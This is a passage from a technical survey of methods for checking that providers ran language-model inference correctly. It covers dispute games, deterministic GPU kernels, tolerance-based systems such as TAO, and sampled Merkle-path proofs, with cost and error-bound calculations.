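A dispute game can rule against an honest provider if the agreed program doesn't specify how to round. Several groups have tried to prevent this by making every honest run produce the same bits. Arun and colleagues name Agatha (2021), a smart contract for checking neural network inference, as the closest predecessor to their dispute system. opML followed in 2024.

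### Whole numbers and a small virtual machine

For opML, Conway and colleagues replaced floating-point numbers with fixed-point numbers, which are whole numbers of some agreed unit. If the unit is 0.001, a computer stores 65504 as 65,504,000 and 0.001 as 1. The four products that gave different totals on an A100 and an L40S (65504, 0.001, −65504 and 0.001) then add up to 0.002 in any order, because adding whole numbers involves no rounding. Rounding the model's weights and activations to the nearest unit loses some accuracy, though Conway and colleagues expect the loss to be minimal. They also use a software floating-point library that gives the same results on every processor.

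These systems compile the same source code twice. One version runs at full speed on ordinary CPUs and GPUs and produces the answer. The other runs on a small MIPS virtual machine, a type Optimism also uses, and is needed only in a dispute. A contract on Ethereum can run any single instruction of this second version.

Running a whole language model in the virtual machine would be impractical, because the virtual machine can't use a GPU and is limited to 4 GB of memory, while a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 26 GB. opML therefore splits the dispute into two phases. The parties first run the model at full speed and compare results operator by operator until they find the one where their results diverge. They then translate only that operator into virtual machine instructions and search those instructions for the point where they diverge. The virtual machine loads weights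 and activations only when an instruction needs them, and a validity proof shows that the second phase starts from the state the parties agreed on in the first.

Suppose a model has 1,000 operators and each takes a billion instructions. The two phases need 10 + 30 = 40 rounds, the same number as a single search through all trillion instructions. But the parties run only a billion instructions in the slow virtual machine instead of a trillion. Conway and colleagues could run the 7-billion-parameter model on a PC with 32 GB of memory and no GPU.

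opML needs its own small inference engine and a converted copy of each model, so it cannot check answers from an engine such as vLLM. Later designs kept the search in phases but went back to floating-point numbers.

### How Verde finds the disputed operator

Verde, the dispute system by Arun and colleagues, is mainly for training, but they say it extends directly to inference. Each provider keeps a list of the operators it ran. Each entry contains the operator's type and settings, its connections to other operators, and a hash of each of its input and output tensors. A Merkle root over the entries commits the provider to the whole step.

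Suppose a customer sends one prompt to two providers, receives two different answers of 500 tokens each, and acts as the referee. If each forward pass counts as a step, the dispute could go as follows:

1. Both providers send a hash of their state after every 25 tokens. The hashes match at token 300 and differ at token 325.
2. Both rerun these 25 tokens and send a hash for each. The first difference is at token 317.
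3. Both send the hashes of all operator entries for that forward pass. For 1,000 operators, this comes to 32 KB per provider. The referee checks each list against the Merkle root the provider has already sent, and finds that the lists first differ at entry 412.
4. Both providers reveal entry 412 in full, and the referee compares the two versions.

A provider can send dozens of hashes in one message, so Verde doesn't use a binary search. With 20 hashes per round, the providers repeat less than 6% of the original computation. The referee's next step depends on how the two entries differ.

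| Difference in the entry | How the referee decides |
|---|---|
| Operator type, settings or connections | It compares both entries with the agreed model |
| Hash of an input that is a weight | It asks for a Merkle proof that the hash belongs to the agreed weights |
| Hash of an input from an earlier operator | It looks up that operator's output hash, on which both providers agree |
| Hash of an output | It obtains the inputs, runs the operator and compares the result |

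The referee does arithmetic only in the last case. A provider that served a 4-bit copy of the model and truthfully reported that copy's weight hashes would lose as soon as it had to prove that one of them belonged to the agreed weights. If it reported the hashes of the agreed weights instead, its outputs would not match what those weights produce, and the referee would find this by running one operator.

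Arun and colleagues estimate that running one operator takes about a hundredth of the computing resources of running the whole model. The largest operator in most language models is a matrix multiplication in the attention step, and the referee can split it into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of memory. Refereeing is therefore feasible on a customer's laptop, but not in an Ethereum contract, because Ethereum has no built-in floating-point arithmetic. They left a version for Ethereum to future work.

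### RepOps and the cost of a fixed order

Verde needs both providers and the referee to get the same bits from each operator, whichever GPUs they use, so Arun and colleagues wrote a library called RepOps. In a matrix multiplication, RepOps lets the GPU compute different entries of the result in parallel, but adds the products within each entry one after another in a fixed order. It also includes its own versions of functions such as exp and tanh, whose usual implementations can differ between processors.

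In the earlier dispute between providers using an A100 and an L40S, a referee added the four products in FP32 from left to right, got 0.001, and rejected both providers' results. With RepOps, both providers would have got 0.001 too. A dispute game only requires everyone to get the same result, even though 0.001 is further from the exact answer of 0.002 than the A100's result was.

The fixed order leaves some of the GPU's capacity unused. Arun and colleagues measured the extra running time compared with PyTorch, a standard machine learning framework, with both in FP32:

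| Task | GPU | Extra time with RepOps |
|---|---|---|
| Large matrix multiplication | T4 | About 35% |
| Large matrix multiplication | RTX 3090 | 60% to 70% |
| Llama with 1 billion parameters, inference | A100 (40 GB) | 58% |
| The same model, inference | T4 | 218% |
| Llama with 8 billion parameters, inference | A100 (80 GB) | 98% |

Their paper's introduction gives a lower overhead for large matrices, less than 30%, which does not match these benchmarks. The overhead is much higher for small matrices, around 200% at a size of 256, because they offer less work to do in parallel.

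Customers also have to pay at least two providers. For the 1-billion-parameter model on an A100, two runs that each take 58% longer cost 3.16 times as much as one ordinary run. The real difference is probably larger, since most providers serve models in 16-bit or smaller formats, which cost much less to run than FP32. RepOps supports only FP32 because GPUs follow the relevant standard less consistently in FP16. It also runs only on a single GPU, which rules out the largest models.

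Arun and colleagues compare RepOps with a method for checking training by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in which the trainer computes in a more precise format, such as FP64, and rounds each result to FP32. The rounding usually removes small differences between GPUs, except when a value lies almost exactly halfway between two FP32 numbers, so that one GPU would round up and another down. In these cases, the trainer records which way it rounded, and the checker rounds the same way. The method slowed GPT-2 training by 20% to 40%, less than the 67% that RepOps added for the 1-billion-parameter Llama, but it required 18 MB of records per training step. It also fails if the differences between GPUs are too large for the extra precision to remove.

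Even perfect reproducibility doesn't help if both providers cheat in the same way. Conway and colleagues calculate that if each of ten validators has a 50% chance of being dishonest, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one is honest. This calculation assumes that the validators act independently, but Arun and colleagues warn that providers might collude, or that faults could affect several of them at once if they use the same data centre.

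### Batch-invariant kernels and what they cost

Commercial endpoints mostly use fast 16-bit engines, whose developers have taken on the narrower problem of trying to stop other customers' requests from changing the result when the GPU and software are fixed. Thinking Machines' batch-invariant kernels were the first widely used solution.

Thinking Machines changed three types of operator. For normalization, one core handles each token's whole sum, even if a small batch leaves other cores idle. For matrix multiplication, the engine uses a single kernel configuration for all batch sizes. Attention is harder because it adds up contributions from all earlier tokens. Unless several cores share that sum, a long text with few other requests would leave most of the GPU idle. An ordinary kernel might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four groups of 250, but use a different number of groups when the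 server is busier. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the group size at 256, giving three full groups and one of 232, so the number of groups depends only on the length of the text.

Later accounts disagree about how much this slows inference. Cankaya puts the loss of throughput at about 20%, whereas Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, puts it at 61.5%. Both figures are based on the original post, but they describe different measurements. The 20% is the performance lost by the matrix multiplication kernel alone, compared with NVIDIA's cuBLAS library. The 61.5% comes from a test of a complete server running Qwen3-8B on one GPU to generate 1,000 texts of 90 to 110 tokens. Standard vLLM took 26 seconds, a first deterministic version took 55, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42. The improved version therefore took 61.5% longer than standard vLLM (42/26 = 1.615),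 which corresponds to 38% lower throughput. Thinking Machines had put little effort into optimizing any of these kernels.

The 20% also depends on the hardware and matrix shapes. Gond and colleagues tested the same matrix multiplication kernel on one operator of an 8-billion-parameter Llama and found that the kernel's peak speed was 63% below that of cuBLAS.

The engine SGLang soon added a deterministic mode based on these kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that this mode took 34% more time on average (24% to 46%) for Qwen3-8B on an H200 with the two faster attention backends. The mode also accepts a seed for each request, so it can reproduce sampled texts as well as greedy ones. LMSYS still recommended it mainly for debugging, and it did not yet support mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has since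 reported much less overhead. According to Cankaya, DeepSeek's technical report on DeepSeek-V4 (April 2026) describes batch-invariant, deterministic inference for a large mixture-of-experts model, with minimal overhead across all kernels and negligible overhead for decoding.

Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, explain why the overhead can be so small. Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and the batch affects the result only because the engine uses the batch size to choose between kernels. In one attention routine for Llama-3.1-70B, just 3 of the 26 choices depended on the batch. Detent finds the few values through which the batch influences these choices and replaces them with constants tuned to the expected traffic. On four H100 GPUs, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per output token as the standard engines, while the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took about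 1.6 to 10.3 times as long.

A provider that used Detent would have to commit to these constants, since different values can produce different bits. It would also want to change them when its traffic changed, because constants tuned for one type of workload made another up to 4.17 times slower. Each change would create a new version for auditors to track.

### Making only some requests reproducible

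Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in a batch, even if only one customer needs a reproducible answer. In a test by Gond and colleagues, SGLang generated 931 tokens per second for 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 required determinism, the rate fell to 415.

LLM-42 lets the engine generate a few tokens with its usual fast kernels and then checks them. Suppose the last confirmed token is "born" and the engine continues with "in", "New" and "York". A second pass of the same model reads all four tokens at once. This pass always processes a fixed number of tokens, with padding if necessary, so it adds numbers in the same order every time. If it also predicts "in" after "born" but predicts "Queens" after "in", the engine keeps "in", replaces "New" with "Queens", discards "York" and continues from there. The engine also overwrites the cached attention data with the values from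 the second pass, so none of the fast kernels' rounding remains.

Rollbacks are rare enough for LLM-42 to work well. In one test, more than half of the requests needed none. A mismatch discards every token after it, so checking 32 tokens at a time meant recomputing 6.8% of tokens, compared with 46% for 256 at a time. When one request in 11 was deterministic, LLM-42 generated 911 tokens per second. The customer receives tokens only after the check, so the text arrives in small bursts.

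LLM-42 would also reduce an auditor's work, because a re-executor would need to repeat only the processing of the prompt and the checking passes.

Two other systems fix the shape of the computation instead of the kernels. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches so that the model always runs on the same shapes, since most kernels give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch of a given size. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego et al., 2026) always puts a protected request in a row of the same width in a batch of the same size, while the other requests vary. BlockLock added less than 1% to the running time of standard PyTorch batching and took less than half as long as vLLM's batch-invariant mode. However, it guarantees identical bits only for a fixed batch size, and the number of requests on a commercial endpoint changes constantly.

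If customers had to mark the requests they wanted to be reproducible, the provider would know which ones might be audited. A provider that faces random audits must therefore make all its answers reproducible. LLM-42 can also run with every request deterministic. In that setting, it was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads and 6% slower in the other.

### Vosti's proof for a whole engine

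Token-by-token generation often failed to match a single pass on standard vLLM, and it also failed to match with one version of SGLang's deterministic mode. Qin and colleagues found that all 384 positions matched for Llama 3.1 8B with one attention backend, but only 3 matched with another, because the second backend uses different algorithms for reading a prompt and for generating text.

The inference engine Vosti comes with a computer-checked proof that, for a fixed model and deployment, two requests with the same prompt and the same sampling state get identical logits at every position. The first part of the proof shows that every piece of cached attention data equals what the model would compute from scratch, even after the engine has shared, moved or deleted parts of the cache. This part needed about 65,000 lines of proof for 14,000 lines of engine code. The second part shows that the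 GPU kernels perform the same operations on a token in the same order, whatever else is in the batch.

Vosti also passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but was slower than SGLang's deterministic modes. Its proof assumes that the compiler and the GPU work correctly, and doesn't show that the engine runs the right model. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine that always returned zeros would be deterministic, so an auditor still has to check the output against the committed weights.

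### A referee without a matching GPU

None of these serving systems makes an H100 round the same way as an A100. So except with RepOps, whose FP32 arithmetic is slower, checking floating-point inference exactly seems to require the same type of GPU that the provider used. Cankaya removed this requirement with a program that runs on ordinary CPUs and predicts every bit a particular NVIDIA GPU will produce.

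The emulator copies the GPU's arithmetic at three levels. First, a tensor core aligns a group of products to the largest one, cuts off the digits that no longer fit, and adds the rest as whole numbers. The emulator does the same, using the group size and number of digits of each GPU type. Second, GPUs compute functions such as exponentials with built-in approximations that differ slightly from the standard result. Cankaya therefore recorded the GPU's output for every possible 32-bit input, which takes a 4 GB table for one function. Third, the emulator must combine the groups in the same order as the software, so Cankaya compiled a catalogue of the kernels that cuBLAS selects for each matrix shape.

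Cankaya compared the emulator's results with those from real GPUs, using Qwen3-4B. For the feed-forward part of a layer, every intermediate value matched on an A100, an L40, an L40S and an H100. For the attention part, all 71 million values matched for a text of 4,000 tokens. The emulator does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models or processors from manufacturers other than NVIDIA. On H100s, NVIDIA's library sometimes uses undocumented kernels for texts shorter than 250 tokens.

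Emulation is slow, but auditors can check samples. Cankaya considers a day's audit of 3,200 texts, each 6,000 tokens long, from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. If the operator had misreported 0.1% of its records, the audit would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The computation would need tens to hundreds of CPUs.

A referee in a Verde-style dispute would do much less work, because it would emulate only one operator. The commitment could define the correct result as what an A100 would produce with the stated kernels. In the earlier dispute between two honest providers, the referee could then confirm the A100 provider's result for step 3 instead of relying on its own rounding. The L40S provider would have to use an A100 or the emulator before challenging that result, since its own GPU would compute a different one. No provider would lose a bond because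 of its hardware, as long as everyone knew which GPU's arithmetic applied.

### Exact verdicts, slower service and willing providers

Exact reproducibility makes audits much more effective. In the earlier example, where 85% of honest answers failed a hash comparison, the penalty had to exceed $1.33. If no honest answer fails, the minimum penalty falls to $0.20, and honest providers lose nothing.

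The provider pays for deterministic inference on every request, audited or not. Suppose an answer costs $0.001 to compute and auditors re-execute 1% of answers, so that audits cost $0.00001 per answer. If deterministic inference takes 35% longer and costs rise in proportion, it adds $0.00035 per answer, or 35 times as much as the audits. With Detent's slowdown of 4% to 17%, it would still add 4 to 17 times as much. Cankaya's approach avoids the slowdown, but the auditor has to recreate the recorded conditions of each forward pass.

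Determinism also limits the choice of hardware. According to one version of vLLM's documentation, the batch-invariant mode requires H100-class or newer GPUs, which excludes the A100. A provider with several types of GPU would need a separate commitment for each type and would have to state which type produced an answer. When a model runs on several GPUs, the engine must also fix the order in which they combine their partial sums. vLLM does this by turning off some of its faster methods for combining them.

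Customers cannot impose any of this themselves, because only the provider can turn on a deterministic mode or keep the records. But the provider may have its own reasons to adopt deterministic kernels. In reinforcement learning, one program generates texts and another uses them to update the model, and rounding differences between the two can make training collapse. Both Thinking Machines and Xin and colleagues saw this happen with standard engines, while comparable runs with bit-identical results remained stable. Qin and colleagues report that DeepSeek uses batch-invariant kernels in its training software. A company that already trains this way could serve its models reproducibly with less extra work, but it would still have to disclose its settings to whoever checks the answers.

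## Dispute systems that allow a numerical tolerance

Deterministic kernels slow down every request, including the ones nobody disputes. Providers could keep their fast kernels if the dispute game accepted small numerical differences between honest results. TAO (Yao et al., EuroSys 2026) is the main system of this kind. It applies a tolerance to the output of each operator, whereas Karvonen et al. apply a statistical tolerance to the tokens of the finished text.

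### TAO's four phases

During setup, the model's owner commits to the weights and the operator graph. The owner also runs the model on several types of GPU, measures how much each operator's output varies between them, and commits to a threshold for each operator.

In the optimistic phase, the provider answers a request using the GPU maker's normal kernels and posts a commitment to the input and output. If nobody objects within the challenge window, a coordinator releases the customer's payment. The prototype's coordinator is a set of Ethereum contracts, though Yao and colleagues note that a trusted central server could do the same job. Posting a commitment takes about 226,000 gas. At a billionth of an ether per unit of gas and $3,000 per ether, this would cost $0.68, hundreds of times as much as a $0.001 inference. A provider would therefore have to commit to many requests with one Merkle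 root.

The dispute phase starts when a challenger has rerun the model, found a difference above the threshold and put down a deposit. The provider divides the graph into consecutive slices, and the challenger reruns them and names the first one whose output differs too much, thereby accepting everything before that slice, including the slice's inputs. The provider then divides the named slice, and the process repeats until one operator remains. In an exact dispute game, the parties can find the disputed step by comparing hashes, but here even two honest results usually have different hashes, so the challenger has to compare the numbers themselves.

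With two slices per round, a dispute over one forward pass of Qwen3-8B takes 13 rounds and about 2.2 million gas. After its first rerun, the challenger does at most one more forward pass's worth of computation. Yao and colleagues recommend eight to twelve slices, which cuts the number of rounds for BERT-large, a smaller language model, from about eleven to three or four.

In the last phase, both parties agree on the operator and its inputs and disagree only on its output. The challenger can choose between two tests:

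- The provider must prove that every number in its output lies within a rounding bound calculated from the inputs. Anyone can verify this proof.
- A randomly selected committee reruns the operator and votes on whether the output is within the calibrated thresholds.

The public test takes less computation and doesn't require trusting anyone's vote, but it accepts much larger deviations because of how the bound is calculated.

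### How far rounding can move a sum

When a computer adds two floating-point numbers, it returns

(a + b)(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u.

The limit u, called the unit roundoff, is 2⁻²⁴ in FP32, or about 0.00000006. Suppose the computer adds x₁, x₂ and x₃ from left to right. The first addition gives (x₁ + x₂)(1 + δ₁), and the second gives

((x₁ + x₂)(1 + δ₁) + x₃)(1 + δ₂).

Rounding has thus multiplied x₁ and x₂ by (1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂), and x₃ by (1 + δ₂). In a sum of n numbers, each number picks up at most n − 1 such factors. The product of k factors differs from 1 by at most

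γ(k) = ku/(1 − ku), as long as ku is below 1.

The error in the whole sum is therefore at most γ(n − 1) times the sum of the absolute values, regardless of the order of addition. For 4,096 numbers in FP32, γ(4,095) is 2.4 × 10⁻⁴.

The worst case occurs only if every addition rounds as far as possible in the same direction. Normally, many of the errors cancel. If they are independent and average zero, their total grows with the square root of the number of additions, like the distance covered in a random walk. The probabilistic bound replaces γ(k) with

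exp(λ√k·u + ku²/(1 − u)) − 1, which is approximately λ√k·u.

A larger λ makes the bound wider and more likely to hold. Yao and colleagues use λ = 4, for which they say the bound holds with a probability of at least 99.93%. For 4,096 numbers, the bound is 4 × 64 × 2⁻²⁴, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 16 times tighter than the worst-case bound.

Suppose the absolute values of the 4,096 numbers add up to 1,000. The worst-case bound is then 0.244 and the probabilistic bound is 0.015. Assume that the calibrated threshold is 0.001. The three checks would treat a wrong result as follows:

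| Error in the claimed sum | Worst-case bound | Probabilistic bound | Calibrated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| 0.1 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| 0.01 | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| 0.0005 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

Hallman (2021), in *A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums*, supports the 99.93% figure used in TAO by proving a version of the bound that covers all n numbers at once without multiplying the failure probability by n. Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, a study of how to test GPU kernels, cites a weaker version that does include this factor, because the factors of all n numbers have to stay within range together. For 4,096 numbers and λ = 4, the weaker version gives a failure probability of 2.7, which is above 1, so it would guarantee nothing.

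This bound still applies to only one sum. A matrix multiplication can produce a million sums, and the public test fails if a single one is out of range. Shi therefore makes λ depend on the number of outputs. For a million outputs and a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, λ would be 7.7, which nearly doubles the bound. In practice, errors are usually much smaller than even the narrower bound allows.

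The probability also describes a mathematical model of rounding, not how often repeated runs fail. The same sum on the same GPU has the same errors every time, and repetitive data can give them all the same sign. In an example from Shi, rounding 1 + 3/512 to BF16 introduces an error of 1/512. Multiplying 4,096 ones by the rounded number and adding the products gives an error of exactly 8, whereas a bound that treats the errors as independent allows only 1.42. An honest provider whose operator contained such a pattern would fail the check every time.

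For softmax and 35 other common operators that involve more than a sum, TAO bounds the error step by step. At each step, it multiplies the incoming errors by how sensitive the result is to them, then adds the step's own rounding error. TAO doesn't carry bounds from one operator to the next, because over thousands of operators they would become too wide to be useful.

### Thresholds from measured differences

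To calibrate the tighter thresholds, Yao and colleagues ran each model with 50 inputs on four types of GPU: the RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100. For every operator, they compared the outputs of each pair of GPUs number by number, recording absolute and relative differences. They calculated percentiles of these differences, from the 1st to the 100th. For each percentile, they took the largest value across all inputs and GPU pairs and multiplied it by a safety factor of 3.

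The percentiles prevent a provider from making every number slightly wrong. Suppose half of an operator's outputs normally differ by less than 0.000001 and the largest difference is 0.0001. The thresholds would be 0.000003 for the median and 0.0003 for the maximum. If a provider's outputs were all wrong by 0.00005, the error would be below the maximum threshold but far above the median threshold.

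The sample had only fifty inputs, but the percentiles changed little as it grew. Results from ordinary kernel testing give more reason for concern about inputs that differ from the calibration data. *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (2026) replaced developers' hand-picked tolerances with ones based on the 95th percentile of measured errors. The new tolerances were typically about 200 times tighter and caught more bugs, but they also rejected 20 of 1,882 correct runs. When Shi set tolerances at 1.5 times the 95th percentile of earlier errors, between 31% and 41% of later correct runs failed, depending on the software library. On inputs chosen to be numerically difficult, at least 90% of correct runs failed.

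TAO's thresholds are looser because they are three times the largest differences seen. But the calibration inputs for each model came from a standard dataset, while a real provider's customers can send anything. If large positive and negative numbers in a sum nearly cancel, the sum's relative error can be arbitrarily large. A dishonest challenger could look for inputs that cause this, send them to an honest provider and dispute the answers.

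### Results on four models

The evaluation covered the image classifier ResNet-152, the language models BERT-large and Qwen3-8B, and the image generator Stable Diffusion v1-5. For the language models, the measured differences between GPUs were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds. For ResNet-152, the differences and bounds were mostly of similar size.

None of 1,000 honest runs led to a dispute, which is compatible with a true dispute rate of up to about 0.3%. Even that rate would be far better than comparing hashes. Reducing the failure rate from the 85% in the earlier example to 0.3% would lower the minimum penalty from $1.33 to about $0.20, and an honest provider's loss per request from $0.011 to about $0.000006.

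Yao and colleagues also tested whether a dishonest provider could change a model's answer by altering intermediate values while staying within the permitted differences. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, or the highest share where it varied with how unlikely the new answer was.

| Check | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated thresholds | 0% | 0% | 0% |
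| Probabilistic bounds | 0% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Worst-case bounds | 58.6% | 0% | 12.6% |

No attempt passed the calibrated thresholds, even when the thresholds were made three times as wide. This is strong evidence that a provider can't change an answer into an arbitrary different one. It is weaker evidence that a provider can't switch between two likely tokens, because the tests used target tokens picked at random from the whole vocabulary. In the easiest group for Qwen3-8B, the reported averages imply that the target token started roughly 18 logits behind the model's choice. The alterations closed this gap by 0.77 logits on average, or 2.05 with the wider thresholds.

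A shift of 0.77 logits would be enough to change some answers. In the earlier laptop example, the model gave brand A a probability of 40% and brand C 25%. With greedy decoding it would name brand A, but the gap between the two is only ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47 logits. A provider paid by brand C might therefore be able to change the recommendation without exceeding any threshold. Cooper and colleagues found that about 1% of positions had a gap below 0.1 between the two highest logits. If gaps of every size up to 0.77 are about equally common, nearly 8% of positions have a gap below 0.77.

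Yao and colleagues argue that finding suitable alterations costs a provider much more than the fee for the request. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, add that the provider would have to find them before the customer expects an answer, but they consider this a practical obstacle, not a guarantee. An agreed tie-break rule could remove the provider's choice, for instance by using a seed derived from public data to choose between two tokens that score almost equally. But the rule has to define "almost equally". If the limit is 0.1, two GPUs that both run the model correctly may calculate gaps of 0.0999 and 0.1001 for the same pair of tokens, and only the first would apply the tie-break.

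### What a fraud proof means with a tolerance

If two exact runs start from the same input and end with different results, at least one of them contains a wrong step. This no longer follows when each step has a tolerance. If each of 1,000 operators may shift the final result by 0.001, together they could shift it by 1 without any of them breaking a rule, and the dispute game could not identify a faulty operator. Whether this happens has to be measured. In the three models that Yao and colleagues examined, honest differences did not grow systematically from the first operator to the last, and the robustness tests suggest that deliberate differences are also hard to accumulate.

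The tolerance also creates a range of results that only the committee can reject. In the 4,096-number example, an error above 0.015 fails a test that anyone can verify, which is still a fraud proof in the original sense, apart from the small risk built into the probabilistic bound. For an error between 0.001 and 0.015, the only evidence is the committee's vote. *EigenAI* had warned that "consensus would devolve into probabilistic agreement" without identical bits when it argued for exact replay.

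Like any dispute game, TAO needs one honest challenger to start a dispute. Its tight check also needs an honest majority, an assumption that Akbari Nodehi and colleagues associate with methods that combine the results of several machines.

Relying on one honest participant is much safer than relying on an honest majority. Suppose 30% of the available participants are dishonest and will all lie, and the protocol draws 11 at random. The probability that all 11 are dishonest, so that nobody reports a bad result, is about two in a million. The probability that at least six are dishonest and control the vote is 7.8%. A larger committee would reduce this risk but cost more, although each member reruns only one operator and needs less hardware than the challenger.

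The committee also puts honest challengers at risk. An honest challenger can't lose an exact dispute game, but in TAO, a challenger that reports a real deviation within the theoretical bound can lose its deposit if the committee votes the wrong way. The members' pay could also bias the verdict. Yao and colleagues first describe this pay as fixed whatever the outcome, but in their formulas for random audits, the members receive a fee if they clear the provider and a share of its bond if they convict. If the share is larger than the fee, they earn more by convicting.

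Finally, customers need to be able to trust the thresholds. Anyone with the right GPUs can repeat the calibration, but the results will depend on the inputs, GPUs and software they choose, whereas everyone who recomputes the weight root of an open-weight model gets the same value. If the model's owner is also the provider, it could include an unusually inaccurate configuration in the calibration to get thresholds loose enough to hide later shortcuts. A commitment to the thresholds doesn't show that they were reasonable, so customers would have to rely on an independent calibration or repeat it themselves.

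### 32-bit arithmetic and low-precision serving

All of TAO's results are for FP32. The reported overhead of 0.3% for Qwen3-8B is the difference between running the model in FP32 with and without the software settings that make it more deterministic. TAO needs these settings even though it tolerates differences between GPUs. The 0.3% doesn't include the switch from 16-bit formats to FP32, which according to Yuan and colleagues doubles memory use and running time. For a provider that now serves in BF16, TAO as tested could therefore add more overhead than SGLang's deterministic mode, which took 34% longer on average. TAO's advantage is that providers and challengers can use different types of GPU.

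The same formulas would not work for BF16 arithmetic. The unit roundoff of BF16 is 2⁻⁸, so ku is about 16 for 4,096 numbers, and the worst-case formula holds only when ku is below 1. The probabilistic bound is 1.9 times the sum of the absolute values, which is larger than any possible correct result. Hallman estimates that, for a very low failure probability, such bounds stop being informative at about 810 terms in BF16, compared with 52,000 in FP16 and 3.5 trillion in FP32.

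In practice, kernels that take BF16 inputs usually add the products in FP32 and round only the result to BF16. For a result near 12, this rounding can add an error of up to 0.031, twice the probabilistic bound in the earlier example. A more serious problem is that TAO's bounds assume that every operation follows IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, but 16-bit matrix multiplications run on tensor cores or similar units. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) tested three generations of NVIDIA tensor cores and found that they follow none of the standard's rounding modes. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and colleagues, 2026) states more generally that the matrix multipliers in recent GPUs do not conform to the standard.

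Tensor cores cut off digits, so their errors push the result towards zero, as Shi confirmed on two NVIDIA GPUs. These errors don't cancel, so the square-root rule doesn't apply. For 4,096 products, Shi's formula for the A100 gives a bound of 6.1 × 10⁻⁴ times the sum of the products' absolute values, about 40 times TAO's probabilistic bound. In the earlier example, the public test would have to accept errors of up to 0.61 instead of 0.015, plus the final rounding.

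Jin and colleagues measured the effect of numerical precision on a different checking system, in which an enclave recomputes a block of layers and compares the result with the provider's recorded activations. In BF16, honest differences were often about as large as the alterations needed to change a model's answer, so no threshold could reliably separate the two. In FP32, honest differences were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller. They concluded that FP32 should be the minimum precision for verifying inference. Checking one operator at a time might work better in BF16 because errors build up less, but TAO's evaluation did not test this.

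Shi's own method suggests that public tests for low-precision kernels could become tighter. It calculates a separate range for every output from the actual inputs, the number formats and the way the GPU adds, so it needs no sample of typical inputs. In tests of 13 operators, mostly with 16-bit formats, it raised no false alarms in 33,960 correct runs on each of two GPUs. On one of them, it detected 116 of 124 errors that Shi had deliberately introduced, while four sets of fixed tolerances detected 59 to 83. These errors imitated programming mistakes rather than a provider trying to stay within the limits. Shi also points out that if a check on a single run accepts every result a correct implementation could produce, it must also accept a wrong computation whose result falls in the same range.

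### New kernels, expert routing and the challenger's hardware

A new kernel or GPU can round differently from all those used in calibration, so an honest provider that adopts it may exceed the thresholds. Yao and colleagues propose keeping a list of approved configurations and taking new measurements whenever someone wants to add one. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a tolerance-based system for checking training that also requires recalibration when the GPU family or the reference software changes. Until the new thresholds are in place, the committee has to vote by the old ones, even if its members believe the provider is honest. Providers would therefore have to announce kernel updates in advance, much as they would with deterministic inference.

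The system can support quantized models and approximate kernels if the owner commits to each as a separate version and calibrates it. This wouldn't let a provider secretly round the weights to 4 bits. If rounding changes each weight by about 5% in a random direction, a sum of 4,096 equally large products changes by roughly 0.05/64, or 8 × 10⁻⁴, of the sum of their absolute values. This change is three times the worst-case bound in FP32 and about 50 times the probabilistic bound. On tensor cores, it would be only slightly larger than the bound of 6.1 × 10⁻⁴.

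None of the four tested models uses expert routing. In tests by Gu and colleagues, rounding-sized differences changed 15.8% of routing decisions. Including tokens that went to different experts in the calibration makes the thresholds for later operators very loose, but if those tokens are left out, honest providers will exceed the thresholds. Yao and colleagues suggest a tie-break rule here as well.

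Challengers must rerun the whole model before they can start a dispute, so they need its weights and hardware comparable to the provider's. In FP32, the weights alone of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 32 GB, twice as much as in BF16. TAO is therefore best suited to open-weight models of moderate size. Owners of closed-weight models could give approved checkers access, but customers would then have to trust that these checkers look for errors and that enough of them vote honestly.

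## Light clients that check sampled openings or short proofs

Dispute systems depend on a challenger who can rerun the whole model. Some newer protocols let customers, or auditors acting for them, check the provider directly. The provider either reveals small parts of its trace on request or supplies a cryptographic proof.

### One random path through the network

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, treat a model as a network of neurons in layers. The activation of neuron j is

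a(j) = φ(Σ w(i, j) × a(i)),

where the sum runs over the neurons that feed into j (its parents), w(i, j) is the weight between i and j, and φ is a fixed function. The client stores only a Merkle root of the weights. For each request,

1. the provider sends its output and a Merkle root of all the activations,
2. the client picks a random output neuron, then a random parent of that neuron, and so on back to the input,
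3. for each neuron on this path, the provider reveals the activation, the parents' activations and the weights between them, with Merkle proofs,
4. the client checks the proofs and the equation for each neuron.

Suppose a tiny network has the inputs 1 and 2, two hidden neurons and one output, and φ turns negative numbers into 0. The first hidden neuron has weights 2 and 1, so its activation is 4. The second has weights 1 and −1, so its activation is φ(−1) = 0. The output neuron has weights 3 and 5, which gives 12. A provider that wants to claim 17 can commit to hidden activations of 4 and 1, and the check at the output will pass because 3 × 4 + 5 × 1 = 17. If the path continues to the second hidden neuron, the client calculates 0 instead of the committed 1 and rejects the answer. If it continues to the first, the client calculates 4, which matches the committed value, and doesn't detect the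 false claim.

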